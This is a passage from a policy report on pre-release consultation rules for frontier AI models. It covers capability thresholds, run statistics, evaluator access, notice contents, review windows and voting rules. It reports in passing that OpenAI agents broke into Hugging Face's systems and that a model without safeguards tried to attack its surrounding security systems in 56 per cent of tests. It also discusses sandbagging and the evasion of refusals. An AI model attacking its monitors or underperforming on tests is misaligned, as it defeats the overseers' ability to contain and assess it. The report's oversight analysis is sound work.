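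One argument for starting the standstill late is that preliminary results are often wrong, so starting early would mean spending time on models that turn out to be harmless. A more serious argument is that it could discourage disclosure. OpenAI chose to publish its doubts in August, and companies would probably become slower to say "we cannot rule it out" if saying it started a standstill.

A rule can avoid the second problem by depending on test results instead of announcements. OpenAI's framework already has "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a level. If a preliminary score reached a threshold, the developer would have to notify the reviewers and could not release the model until fuller tests ruled out the danger. The astronomers' standstill begins only with a confirmed detection, but an unconfirmed signal does no harm while people check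 it, whereas an AI company may already be running a dangerous model on its own computers before tests confirm the danger.

The August statement also shows how hard it is to hold a company to its own threshold. The 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, the company paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. That complies with the framework only if the new controls met that standard, and the two Astra statements don't make clear whether the controls did.

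### How measurement moves the answer

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AISI, reports that an earlier checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated attack in 3 in 10 runs, and a later one in 6 in 10. A rule covering models that complete at least half their runs would have exempted the earlier checkpoint and covered the later one, although both had the same name.

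The gap could partly be luck. If the two versions were equally good and their 9 successes fell at random among the 20 runs, a gap of three or more would appear about 37 per cent of the time. The later version also finished a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, which the earlier version had never managed, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

The invented developer has the same problem. Suppose its model's true success rate is 30 per cent and each run is independent. The chance of at least 5 successes in 10 runs is

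P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. The sum is about 15 per cent, so roughly one test in seven would put this model over a line of 5 in 10. The table shows how the risk of error changes with 40 runs and a line of 20 successes.

| True success rate | Misleading result | Chance with 10 runs | Chance with 40 runs |
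|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | At least half the runs succeed | 15% | 0.6% |
| 60% | Fewer than half the runs succeed | 17% | 7% |

More runs also narrow the range of plausible true rates. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 3 successes in 10 runs are consistent with any rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, while 12 successes in 40 narrow it to about 17 to 47 per cent. The institute allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so 40 runs could use 4 billion.

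A rule must also count every run. A model with a true success rate of 60 per cent has a 17 per cent chance of succeeding fewer than 5 times in a 10-run test. If the developer gives the model the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance of reporting a score below 5 rises to about 60 per cent.

Test results also depend on the token limit. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens and expected it to do better with more. The institute allows only 2.5 million on its shorter tasks, partly because recent models would otherwise succeed too often for it to measure the differences between them. A threshold therefore has to specify the token limit, the tools and the version tested. It also has to allow for sandbagging, when a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. Under OpenAI's framework, the company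 either finds a way to draw out the model's full ability or assumes a cautious upper limit on it.

Even a perfectly measured success rate might not be enough to decide whether the rule should cover a model, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Real attackers may have fewer chances, since a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Still, a threshold of one complete run in 40 seems more sensible than one of half the runs, because the important change is from a model that can't finish the attack to a model that sometimes can.

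### Hard cases

#### Many small updates

Suppose a rule covers any update that raises a model's success rate by at least 10 percentage points over the previous version. A developer could go from 30 to 35, 40, 45 and 50 per cent without triggering it. If the rule instead compared each update with the last version outsiders reviewed, the update to 40 per cent would trigger it.

The Decoder reported that Anthropic also gave the stronger Mythos Preview checkpoint to its partners. California's law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer sets out in its own framework how it decides what qualifies. The law also counts later training towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but this makes little difference once a model has passed that threshold. OpenAI's framework covers updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains, which would leave out a large gain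 that the company had expected.

Smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one raise a similar problem, because they can acquire its abilities with a fraction of the compute. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's original law covered such models if they cost more than $5 million to train. The amended act has no such provision. A capability test would cover these models without a special clause, provided developers had to test them.

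#### Internal use before any release

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra did not try in any.

California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the European definition leaves out models used for research and development before they reach the market. OpenAI's framework goes further and covers powerful agents that only its own staff use.

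Requiring consultation before every internal experiment would stop research, including research on safeguards. Promptly notifying a government body seems enough for most internal use. A standstill makes more sense before a developer lets a highly capable model act on its own across the company's networks, because the model could then harm outsiders without anyone deciding to release it.

#### A safe product built on a dangerous model

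OpenAI planned to release Astra widely with strong safeguards, but to give only a small group of testers its advanced cyber abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

Safeguards should not exempt a model from a consultation rule, because they can fail. Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its refusals, though other safeguards might have stopped some of those. If someone steals the weights, all the safeguards can fail at once. The decision on whether the rule applies could be based on tests of a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which OpenAI already uses in its own evaluations. The consultation would then cover how strong the safeguards are, and good ones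 would be a reason to let the release proceed.

#### From paid access to open weights

Publishing weights should count as a new release even if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI's framework lists it among the reasons an earlier safety assessment may be out of date, and suggests testing what the model could do if outsiders retrained it.

California's law may not require a second report when a developer publishes the weights of a model it already sells access to, even though publishing them can't be undone. The law requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model" or a substantially modified one. A developer that has sold access for a year and then publishes the same weights could argue that the model is neither new nor modified.

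#### A model no better than one already public

A rule could exempt a model if equally capable weights are already public. Such weights may appear quickly. AISI found that the open-weight model it tested trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Somebody else could therefore publish a similar model before a long standstill ends.

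An exemption needs limits, or each developer will justify its release by pointing to the last one. Open-weight models should be compared only with other open-weight models, because a rival can still switch off paid access to its model. The comparison should also cover every skill the rule is concerned with, since two models that are equally good at hacking may differ in biology. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. But the company must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

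California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form. However, the information must be available from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so a developer can't use this exception just because another company's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer.

### Who sets the line and who applies it

The US National Security Agency's threshold is classified, so a developer has to ask whether its model is covered. Even a published threshold can leave developers unsure. OpenAI's public definition of Critical refers to "many" systems, and two experts could reasonably disagree about how many that is.

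A good public threshold would name the skill, the kind of target, the number of runs and the token budget, and the tester could keep the individual tasks secret. For example, it might cover any model that completes a 32-step attack on an undefended corporate network at least once in 40 runs of 100 million tokens each. The British institute already publishes about this much detail with its results. Secret tasks would also prevent a problem like OpenAI's worry that Astra had seen its test material in training. The tester would have to replace the tasks as models improved, because a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them.

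Leaving the declaration to the developer is quick, since the developer usually sees the results first. Astra is some evidence that this can work, because OpenAI declared the danger itself even though this delayed its product. But under the framework, an internal group of the company's leaders advises both on whether a model has crossed a threshold and on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on each. A company under more commercial pressure might find reasons to conclude that its model has not crossed the threshold. The Lake Lanoux arbitrators would not accept France as the only judge in a similar case.

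The European procedure combines a compute threshold with the European Commission's judgment. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold notifies the Commission, and may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument. It can also designate an unreported model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel under Article 90 of the EU act. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but only if it gives new reasons.

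A consultation rule could copy most of this, but it should also bar the developer from publishing weights while the outside body decides whether the rule applies.

### Errors on each side

A threshold can cover harmless releases or miss dangerous ones. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year. On some test, 95 of them have a true success rate of 30 per cent and 5 have a rate of 60 per cent, and the rule is meant to catch only those 5. If the rule covers models that succeed in at least 5 of 10 runs, it would wrongly cover about 14 of the weaker models and miss about one of the stronger ones. If it covers models that succeed in at least 20 of 40 runs, it would make about one mistake in total.

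When the rule covers releases it shouldn't, the mistake is easy to notice because developers will complain about the delay. Regulators can also count how many consultations changed the release. A low count doesn't prove that the threshold is too low, since the people consulted may have had too little information to object, or the developer may have ignored them.

Missed releases are harder to see. A year without reported incidents proves little, because victims often can't trace an attack to a model. Regulators would have to look for other signs:

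- They could test a random sample of the models that developers declared exempt.
- They could retest exempt models six months later with better tools and larger budgets, since a single test shows only the least a model can do.
- They could look for a cluster of models just below the line, such as training runs that stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

Missing a dangerous open-weight release costs far more than missing one of paid access, so the line for open weights should be lower.

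### The invented developer's two releases

Current laws would not require the developer to wait before either release. If its model and revenue are over the American thresholds, it must publish a report by the time it starts selling access, but it might not have to publish another when it releases the weights. OpenAI's Critical level wouldn't clearly apply, because the definition requires well-protected targets and the test network had no active defenders.

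A rule that covers any model completing the attack at least once in 40 runs would cover releasing this model through paid access. The developer can tell without finishing all 40 runs, because the model has already completed the attack in three of 10. The rule would still apply if the paid product had safeguards, but they would be the developer's best argument for going ahead with the release.

Publishing the weights would count as another release under the rule, even if the developer had already consulted about paid access and nothing had gone wrong. The developer would have to take the version it meant to publish, retrain it as an attacker might, and test the result. It could claim an exemption if one of its four rivals had already published equally capable weights, but an outside body would first have to confirm that they were equally capable.

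## Running the consultation: who is asked, what they see and how long they have

In 2026, government agencies and research groups tested some models before release, and a consultation could build on that work. But developers mostly decided what these testers saw and how long they had.

### Five parties and their interests

A developer should consult people who know something it doesn't. Most of them also stand to gain from the answer they give, and any of them could leak what they learn.

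| Party | What it knows that the developer doesn't | What it could gain | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Secret intelligence about attackers | Early use of the model by its own agencies | The model's weaknesses, if spies get into the agency |
| Independent evaluators | How other companies' models did in similar tests | Fees, publicity and further contracts | Training methods and unpublished results |
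| Operators such as banks and hospitals | Which of their systems they can't repair quickly | A head start over competitors | The launch date and their own weak points |
| Rival developers | How their own similar models failed | A delay for a competitor | The product's design, by copying it |
| The public | Which risks people will accept | A say in the decision | Everything, since attackers read public notices too |

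Hospitals and banks may know things that matter for the release date but would not appear in the developer's tests. A hospital may know that its scanners run on software the manufacturer no longer repairs, and a bank may be unable to change its payment systems in the last weeks of the year. For most of these operators, a two-page warning about the kinds of flaw the model finds, and when the model might go on sale, would be enough. They don't need the weights or working attack code.

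Rival developers understand the technology best and have the strongest reason to object. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's view that no single research team can explore every useful kind of test. Those models were already on sale, so neither company could use its findings to delay the other's launch. Before a release, the developer could ask rivals to propose tests and have a neutral party run them. Rivals would contribute what they know without getting access to the model, though competition law limits what they may discuss.

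Independent evaluators don't sell a competing model, but some have other business with the developer. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that assessors working inside a developer should have no other significant business with it. That is a sensible minimum, but paying for the assessment itself is harder to avoid. OpenAI promises in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that payment never depends on the results, but an assessor hoping for another contract might still soften its report. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that someone else distributes.

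### How government testing works now

The American tester is CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department that recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluations before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that it had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards, which show what an attacker could do after getting round the protections.

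The agreements are voluntary, so the time for testing depends largely on what each developer offers, although the June executive order mentions up to 30 days. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the tests take place in classified environments. Outsiders no longer see the results. Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) stated in June that the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

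By November the centre had no permanent head. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political pressure could change or bury its findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

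Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation, but it publishes some of its findings. A hospital could use the institute's report on Mythos Preview, for example, to judge how far the results applied to its own network. A consultation needs at least one tester that can give the other parties enough information to make that kind of judgment.

Testing time also matters, because a rushed test tends to make a model look less capable than it is, which favours release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. But METR, one of the assessors, said it had relatively little time to test o3 and another model, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively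 little time to test*.

### The evaluators promised in September

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators (outside researchers who work inside the company and can see its internal systems). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". By mid-December Anthropic had given one team this kind of access, and OpenAI had agreed to a narrower arrangement.

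The argument for embedding evaluators with the developer is that tests just before launch come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that such tests could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator could also respond to a consultation faster, since a newcomer might spend the first ten days of a 30-day window learning how the developer's systems work.

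Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-level access to its models. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds access like an employee's.

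OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor and company | Time | What the assessor can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Began in October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, with a few excluded categories | No veto; redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
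| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour | Redactions of confidential information; OpenAI must confirm what staff said, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Redactions; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
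| METR at OpenAI | No length given | Behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not stated in the announcement |

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likens this to contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

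Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports him, because it says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher's complaint that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed in outline to an assessment in early 2027, which will be a good test of whether the relationship deepens.

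Even full access wouldn't make evaluators consultees. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners have a government's legal powers behind them. METR can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic wait for it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight. A consultation rule could fix this by requiring the developer to obtain and reply to the evaluators' report before the release.

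### What the notice must contain

Reviewers can give a useful answer only if they know what the developer plans to release, to whom and with what protections. The table shows how the hypothetical developer might fill in its notice for paid access.

| Item | What the developer must state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | A digital fingerprint of the weights, and the tools and instructions that come with the model | The version from 1 February, with web search and the ability to run code |
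| Test results | Every run, including failures, with its token limit and tools | 3 complete attacks in 10 runs of 100 million tokens |
| Safeguards | What they block, and how often they failed under attack | Refuses requests to break into networks; failed in 40 of 1,000 attempts |
| Release plan | Who gets the model first, who gets it later, and what remains undecided | Paying companies in the spring; weights possibly in the autumn |
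| Withdrawal | Who can stop access, how quickly, and what they can't undo | The head of security can close all accounts within an hour; copied output remains |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the code, so reviewers can check that the published files are the ones they examined. With paid access, customers never receive the files. The developer could also change the safeguards without changing the weights, so reviewers would need to repeat a sample of their tests on the public service after launch.

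The entry on safeguards needs evidence from versions of the model both with and without them, because safeguards can fail. OpenAI has given some cybersecurity and biology testers both versions. Some organisations could also read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests).

As the Haringey ruling suggests, the developer should also list the alternatives it considered, such as selling access only to vetted security teams.

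### Secrets and dangerous findings

A developer has legitimate reasons to keep parts of the notice private. Rivals could copy its training methods, and attackers could use a detailed account of how the model breaks into networks. But a developer that decides alone what to remove can also remove the evidence against the release.

OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts treat the output of an unreleased model as confidential, along with any work a tester produces by using it, and require written approval before publication. A tester who found a serious danger would therefore need OpenAI's permission to warn a hospital before the release, when a warning would be most useful.

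Some newer arrangements better protect outside evaluators' freedom to speak publicly. Anthropic can require METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can also explain publicly what limited its work.

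A rule on staff conversations can still keep important information from readers. For example, if an employee tells Apollo that a safeguard was switched off for a week, but the logs don't show it and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can't publish the claim. It can report that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim, but readers won't know what the claim was.

Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a consultation, the complete report should also go to someone outside the company, such as a government reviewer with the necessary security clearance. Each party would see the parts it needed:

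- The lead reviewer would see everything, including the model without safeguards.
- Operators would see the kinds of software affected and the steps they could take.
- The public would see the scores, the release plan and each reviewer's conclusion, including any doubts about what the developer had removed.

Newly discovered software flaws need a delay before publication so that someone can repair them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix what they find before it becomes public. That is reasonable as long as the lead reviewer hears about the flaws at once and the release waits for the repair. Otherwise a developer could use the delay to release the system before the public learns of the danger.

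Reviewers should keep individual test questions secret, as with the network attack tasks. CAISSI and the company Scale AI withheld 600 chemistry questions but published the best models' scores, which were about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

### How long the window should be

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about four months. After that time, someone else may have published weights as capable as those under review, in which case waiting longer would protect very little.

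To compare window lengths, suppose the model has a serious hidden flaw. Reviewers have the same chance of finding it on each day they look, and would need 30 days on average. The chance that they find it within t days is then

P = 1 − e^(−t/30)

| Window | Share of a four-month lead | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 63% |
| 60 days | 50% | 86% |
| 90 days | 75% | 95% |
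| 270 days | 225% | Over 99.9% |

If reviewers take 30 days on average to find a flaw, extending the window from 30 to 60 days raises the chance of catching it by 23 percentage points. Extending the window from 90 days to the Cartagena Protocol's 270 adds only 5 points and takes another 180 days. The 30-day average is invented, though. If reviewers needed 90 days on average, a 60-day window would catch only about half of such flaws. Regulators should therefore record how long reviewers took to find each real flaw and adjust the window.

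The little experience so far suggests that a few days is far too short. Three outside researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details. An incident investigation differs from a review before release, but both involve reading large numbers of test records.

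A reasonable starting point is 30 days of consultation for paid access, which the developer can withdraw, and 60 days for open weights, with the option to extend the 60 days once by 30. Sixty days would allow a six-week assessment like Transluce's and more than two weeks to discuss its results.

The four-month figure is an imperfect guide because it comes from a time when there was no consultation rule. If the rule also delayed the other developers of open-weight models, the gap would grow and a longer window would protect more. The figure is also the wrong comparison for paid access, because customers can switch to a closed rival that may be only weeks behind.

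### Silence, and when to stop the clock

Suppose an agency receives 24 covered releases a year and can review 12. If its silence counts as permission, 12 models are released without a completed review. If its silence counts as refusal, 12 developers are still waiting at the end of the year, and at that pace the next to apply would wait 12 months, three times the open-weight lead. CAISSI, with a budget of $10 million and no permanent head, could plausibly fall behind like this.

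If the agency doesn't answer by the deadline, the developer should be allowed to offer paid access to the system, but it should have to wait for an answer before publishing the weights. Under a consultation rule, the answer needn't be favourable, but somebody must have examined the weights before they are published. To stop an overloaded agency from blocking a release by not answering, the rule could pass the file to a second reviewer when the first misses its deadline.

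Only the lead reviewer's silence should count this way, because a developer might send its warning to 500 hospitals, and some of them will never reply.

The consultation period should start only once reviewers have a complete notice and working access to the model, and it should pause while the developer owes them information. To prevent repeated pauses, reviewers could get one chance, in the first 10 days of a 30-day period, to list what is missing. If they ask for a safeguard test on day 10 and the developer delivers it six days later, the period ends on day 36 instead of day 30. A shortage of reviewers shouldn't pause the period, since the developer can't control it.

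If the developer changes the model substantially during the consultation period, the period should start again, as it does for redrafted regulations in the European Union. A fix that reviewers asked for should require repeating only the tests it affects. Otherwise the developer would have a reason to leave a known problem unfixed.

### Asking the public

Some people want to require the public's consent, not just invite its comments. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably. These conditions apply to development, so they would have to be met long before a company had a model to release.

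The statement doesn't define strong public buy-in. Counting its signatures wouldn't measure buy-in, because the count leaves out people who disagree. Applying the condition would require deciding which public to ask, what to ask them and how large a majority is enough.

The Future of Life Institute also polled 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only about 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The sampling error on the first figure is about 2 percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that the institute campaigns for the ban, and the wording of such questions can change the answers considerably. The poll is good evidence that many Americans want conditions on superintelligence, but it doesn't show whether they would accept a particular model with particular safeguards.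 It also leaves out the roughly 96 per cent of the world's population who live outside the United States.

Deliberation gives people time to learn about the subject before they answer. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave, and surveyed them before and after. In 2024 Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI with 60 people chosen by lot. Both exercises dealt with general principles. The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which reviewed recombinant DNA experiments in 1976, is a closer precedent because it had to recommend whether specific work could go ahead.

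A panel of 60 is too small to estimate national opinion. If the country were evenly divided, a random panel could be 13 percentage points off in either direction. A better method might combine a panel with a poll. The panel would study the question for several weekends and write a neutral description of the risks and benefits. Pollsters would then use that description to poll a few thousand people in each participating country, and repeat the poll some months later to see whether support lasted. Legislators would set the required majority beforehand, so that nobody could choose it after seeing the result.

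A full public consultation would take most of a year, so it can't happen for every release. It could settle which kinds of release the public accepts, for example whether it accepts open weights for models that can complete a network attack. For a single release, the public could get a summary and three weeks to comment.

### Signs of a consultation in form only

A developer can follow every step of the procedure without any intention of changing its plan. Outsiders can look for several signs of this:

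- The notice comes late. If the developer has already sold advance subscriptions or promised a launch date, an objection would be expensive to accept.
- The released model differs from the one under review, even if both have the same name, as two versions of Mythos Preview did.
- Objectors get no written reply of the kind that OpenAI gave its gpt-oss reviewers.
- The developer reports how many people it invited but not how many answered.

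One of these signs alone may have an innocent explanation, such as a last-day security repair that changes the fingerprint. The developer could make the signs visible by keeping a dated public record of each notice, question and reply, with secret details removed.

### A timetable for the invented developer

Suppose the model completes the simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs on Monday 1 February 2027, and the rule uses the windows suggested above.

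| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The developer tells the lead reviewer about the result, and the standstill on paid access begins |
| 8 February | Reviewers receive the full notice and access to the model; the 30-day window opens, along with three weeks of public comment |
| 18 February | Reviewers ask for a missing safeguard test, and the clock stops |
| 24 February | The developer delivers the test, and the clock restarts |
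| 1 March | Public comment closes |
| 16 March | The window ends |
| 19 March | The developer publishes its decision and written replies to objections |
| 22 March | Paid access may open |
| 5 July | The developer sends a second notice, for the weights, and a 60-day window opens |
| 3 September | The window ends; if the lead reviewer has not answered, a second reviewer takes over |
| 10 September | If the lead reviewer answered in time, the developer publishes its decision and replies |
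| 17 September | The weights may be published |
| 4 October | If the second reviewer took over, its answer is due, and the weights stay private until the developer has replied |

The 30-day window for paid access delays the sale by 49 days, because the developer also needs time to prepare the notice, answer a question and reply to objections. That is about 40 per cent of the four-month lead. The developer could save most of the first week by preparing the full notice before the first test results arrive.

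By the second notice in July, the developer will have its retraining results and 15 weeks of evidence from paying customers, including attempts to get round the safeguards. If customers have used the model to break into networks, the developer must report that in the notice, even if it closed their accounts the same day.

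## Who can stop a release, and how often each decision rule errs

Under the invented developer's timetable, paid access may open on 22 March even if every reviewer objects. A consent rule has to specify who can refuse a release and how many of them must agree. A rule that stops nearly every harmful release can also stop most of the useful ones.

### Why the most optimistic developer decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier in Australia, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but one importer was enough, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of the unilateralist's curse.

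The unilateralist's curse can arise even when nobody is selfish or biased. In the model, several people each want to act only if the action would do more good than harm. Nobody knows its true value, so each person makes an estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low. The average estimate will usually be close to the truth. But if anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, since the winning bidder is often the one who overvalued the item most.

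Secrets are especially vulnerable to disclosure by a single party. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive*, who believed secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy, worked out the mechanism and published it.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. The most pessimistic person decides, so good actions happen too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and cite the United Nations Security Council as an example, where any one of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

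### Five developers and one harmful release

Suppose the invented developer and its four rivals have equally capable models, and each could publish its model's weights. Publication by any one of them would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each developer's estimate equals the true value plus an independent error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

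A developer publishes if its estimate is above zero, which happens only if its error is greater than 1. The chance of that is

p = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.159

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal error is below x. One developer deciding for all five would therefore publish wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. If any of the five may publish, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 0.58.

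For a majority vote to go wrong, at least three developers must make the mistake:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.028 + 0.003 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.03.

If a release requires all five developers to agree, a mistaken release happens only when all five are wrong. The chance of that is p⁵, or about 0.01 per cent, where p is each developer's chance of being wrong. The developers could instead pool their estimates and act on the average. Their errors partly cancel, so the average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.447. A mistaken release would then require the average to be wrong by more than 1/0.447 = 2.24 standard deviations, which happens 1.3 per cent of the time.

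For a useful release with a true value of +1, the same calculations give the chance of wrongly blocking it.

| Rule for publishing the weights | Harmful release goes ahead (value −1) | Useful release blocked (value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| One developer decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Any one may publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three of five must agree | 3% | 3% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |
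| Pool the estimates and act on the average | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The choice between the voting rules depends on how much worse a harmful release is than a blocked useful one. Suppose 100 harmful and 100 useful releases are proposed. Requiring four votes instead of three would stop about 3 more harmful releases but block about 15 more useful ones, which is worthwhile only if a harmful release is at least five times as bad as a blocked useful one. Requiring five votes instead of four would stop about 0.27 more harmful releases and block about 40 more useful ones, so a harmful release would have to be about 150 times as bad.

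Pooling estimates with a safety margin does better than adding vetoes. If the average estimate had to be above 0.5 instead of zero, a harmful release would go ahead 0.04 per cent of the time and a useful one would be blocked 13 per cent of the time. Both figures are lower than under the four-vote rule.

### When everyone relies on the same tests

These figures assume that the developers make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same test of an undefended network, they may all misjudge how the model would do against defenders. Suppose the correlation between any two developers' errors is 0.5. The variance of the average error is then

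(1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.6

instead of 0.2, and its standard deviation is √0.6, or about 0.775. The average now has to be wrong by only 1.29 standard deviations, which happens about 10 per cent of the time. Adding developers hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number of them, pooling would go wrong about 8 per cent of the time, because averaging can't remove the error they share.

Correlation affects the other rules too. A majority vote lets the harmful release through about 11 per cent of the time instead of 3, and a unanimity rule does so 1.5 per cent of the time instead of 0.01. If anyone may publish, correlation lowers the risk from 58 to 41 per cent, since there are fewer separate chances for someone to be far too optimistic. A regulator would therefore gain more from one reviewer who tests the model against a defended network than from several more who read the same report.

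### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who want to serve the common good and could act, or block others, alone. Under this principle, each person should become less willing to act or block alone, by just enough to cancel the group's overall bias. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

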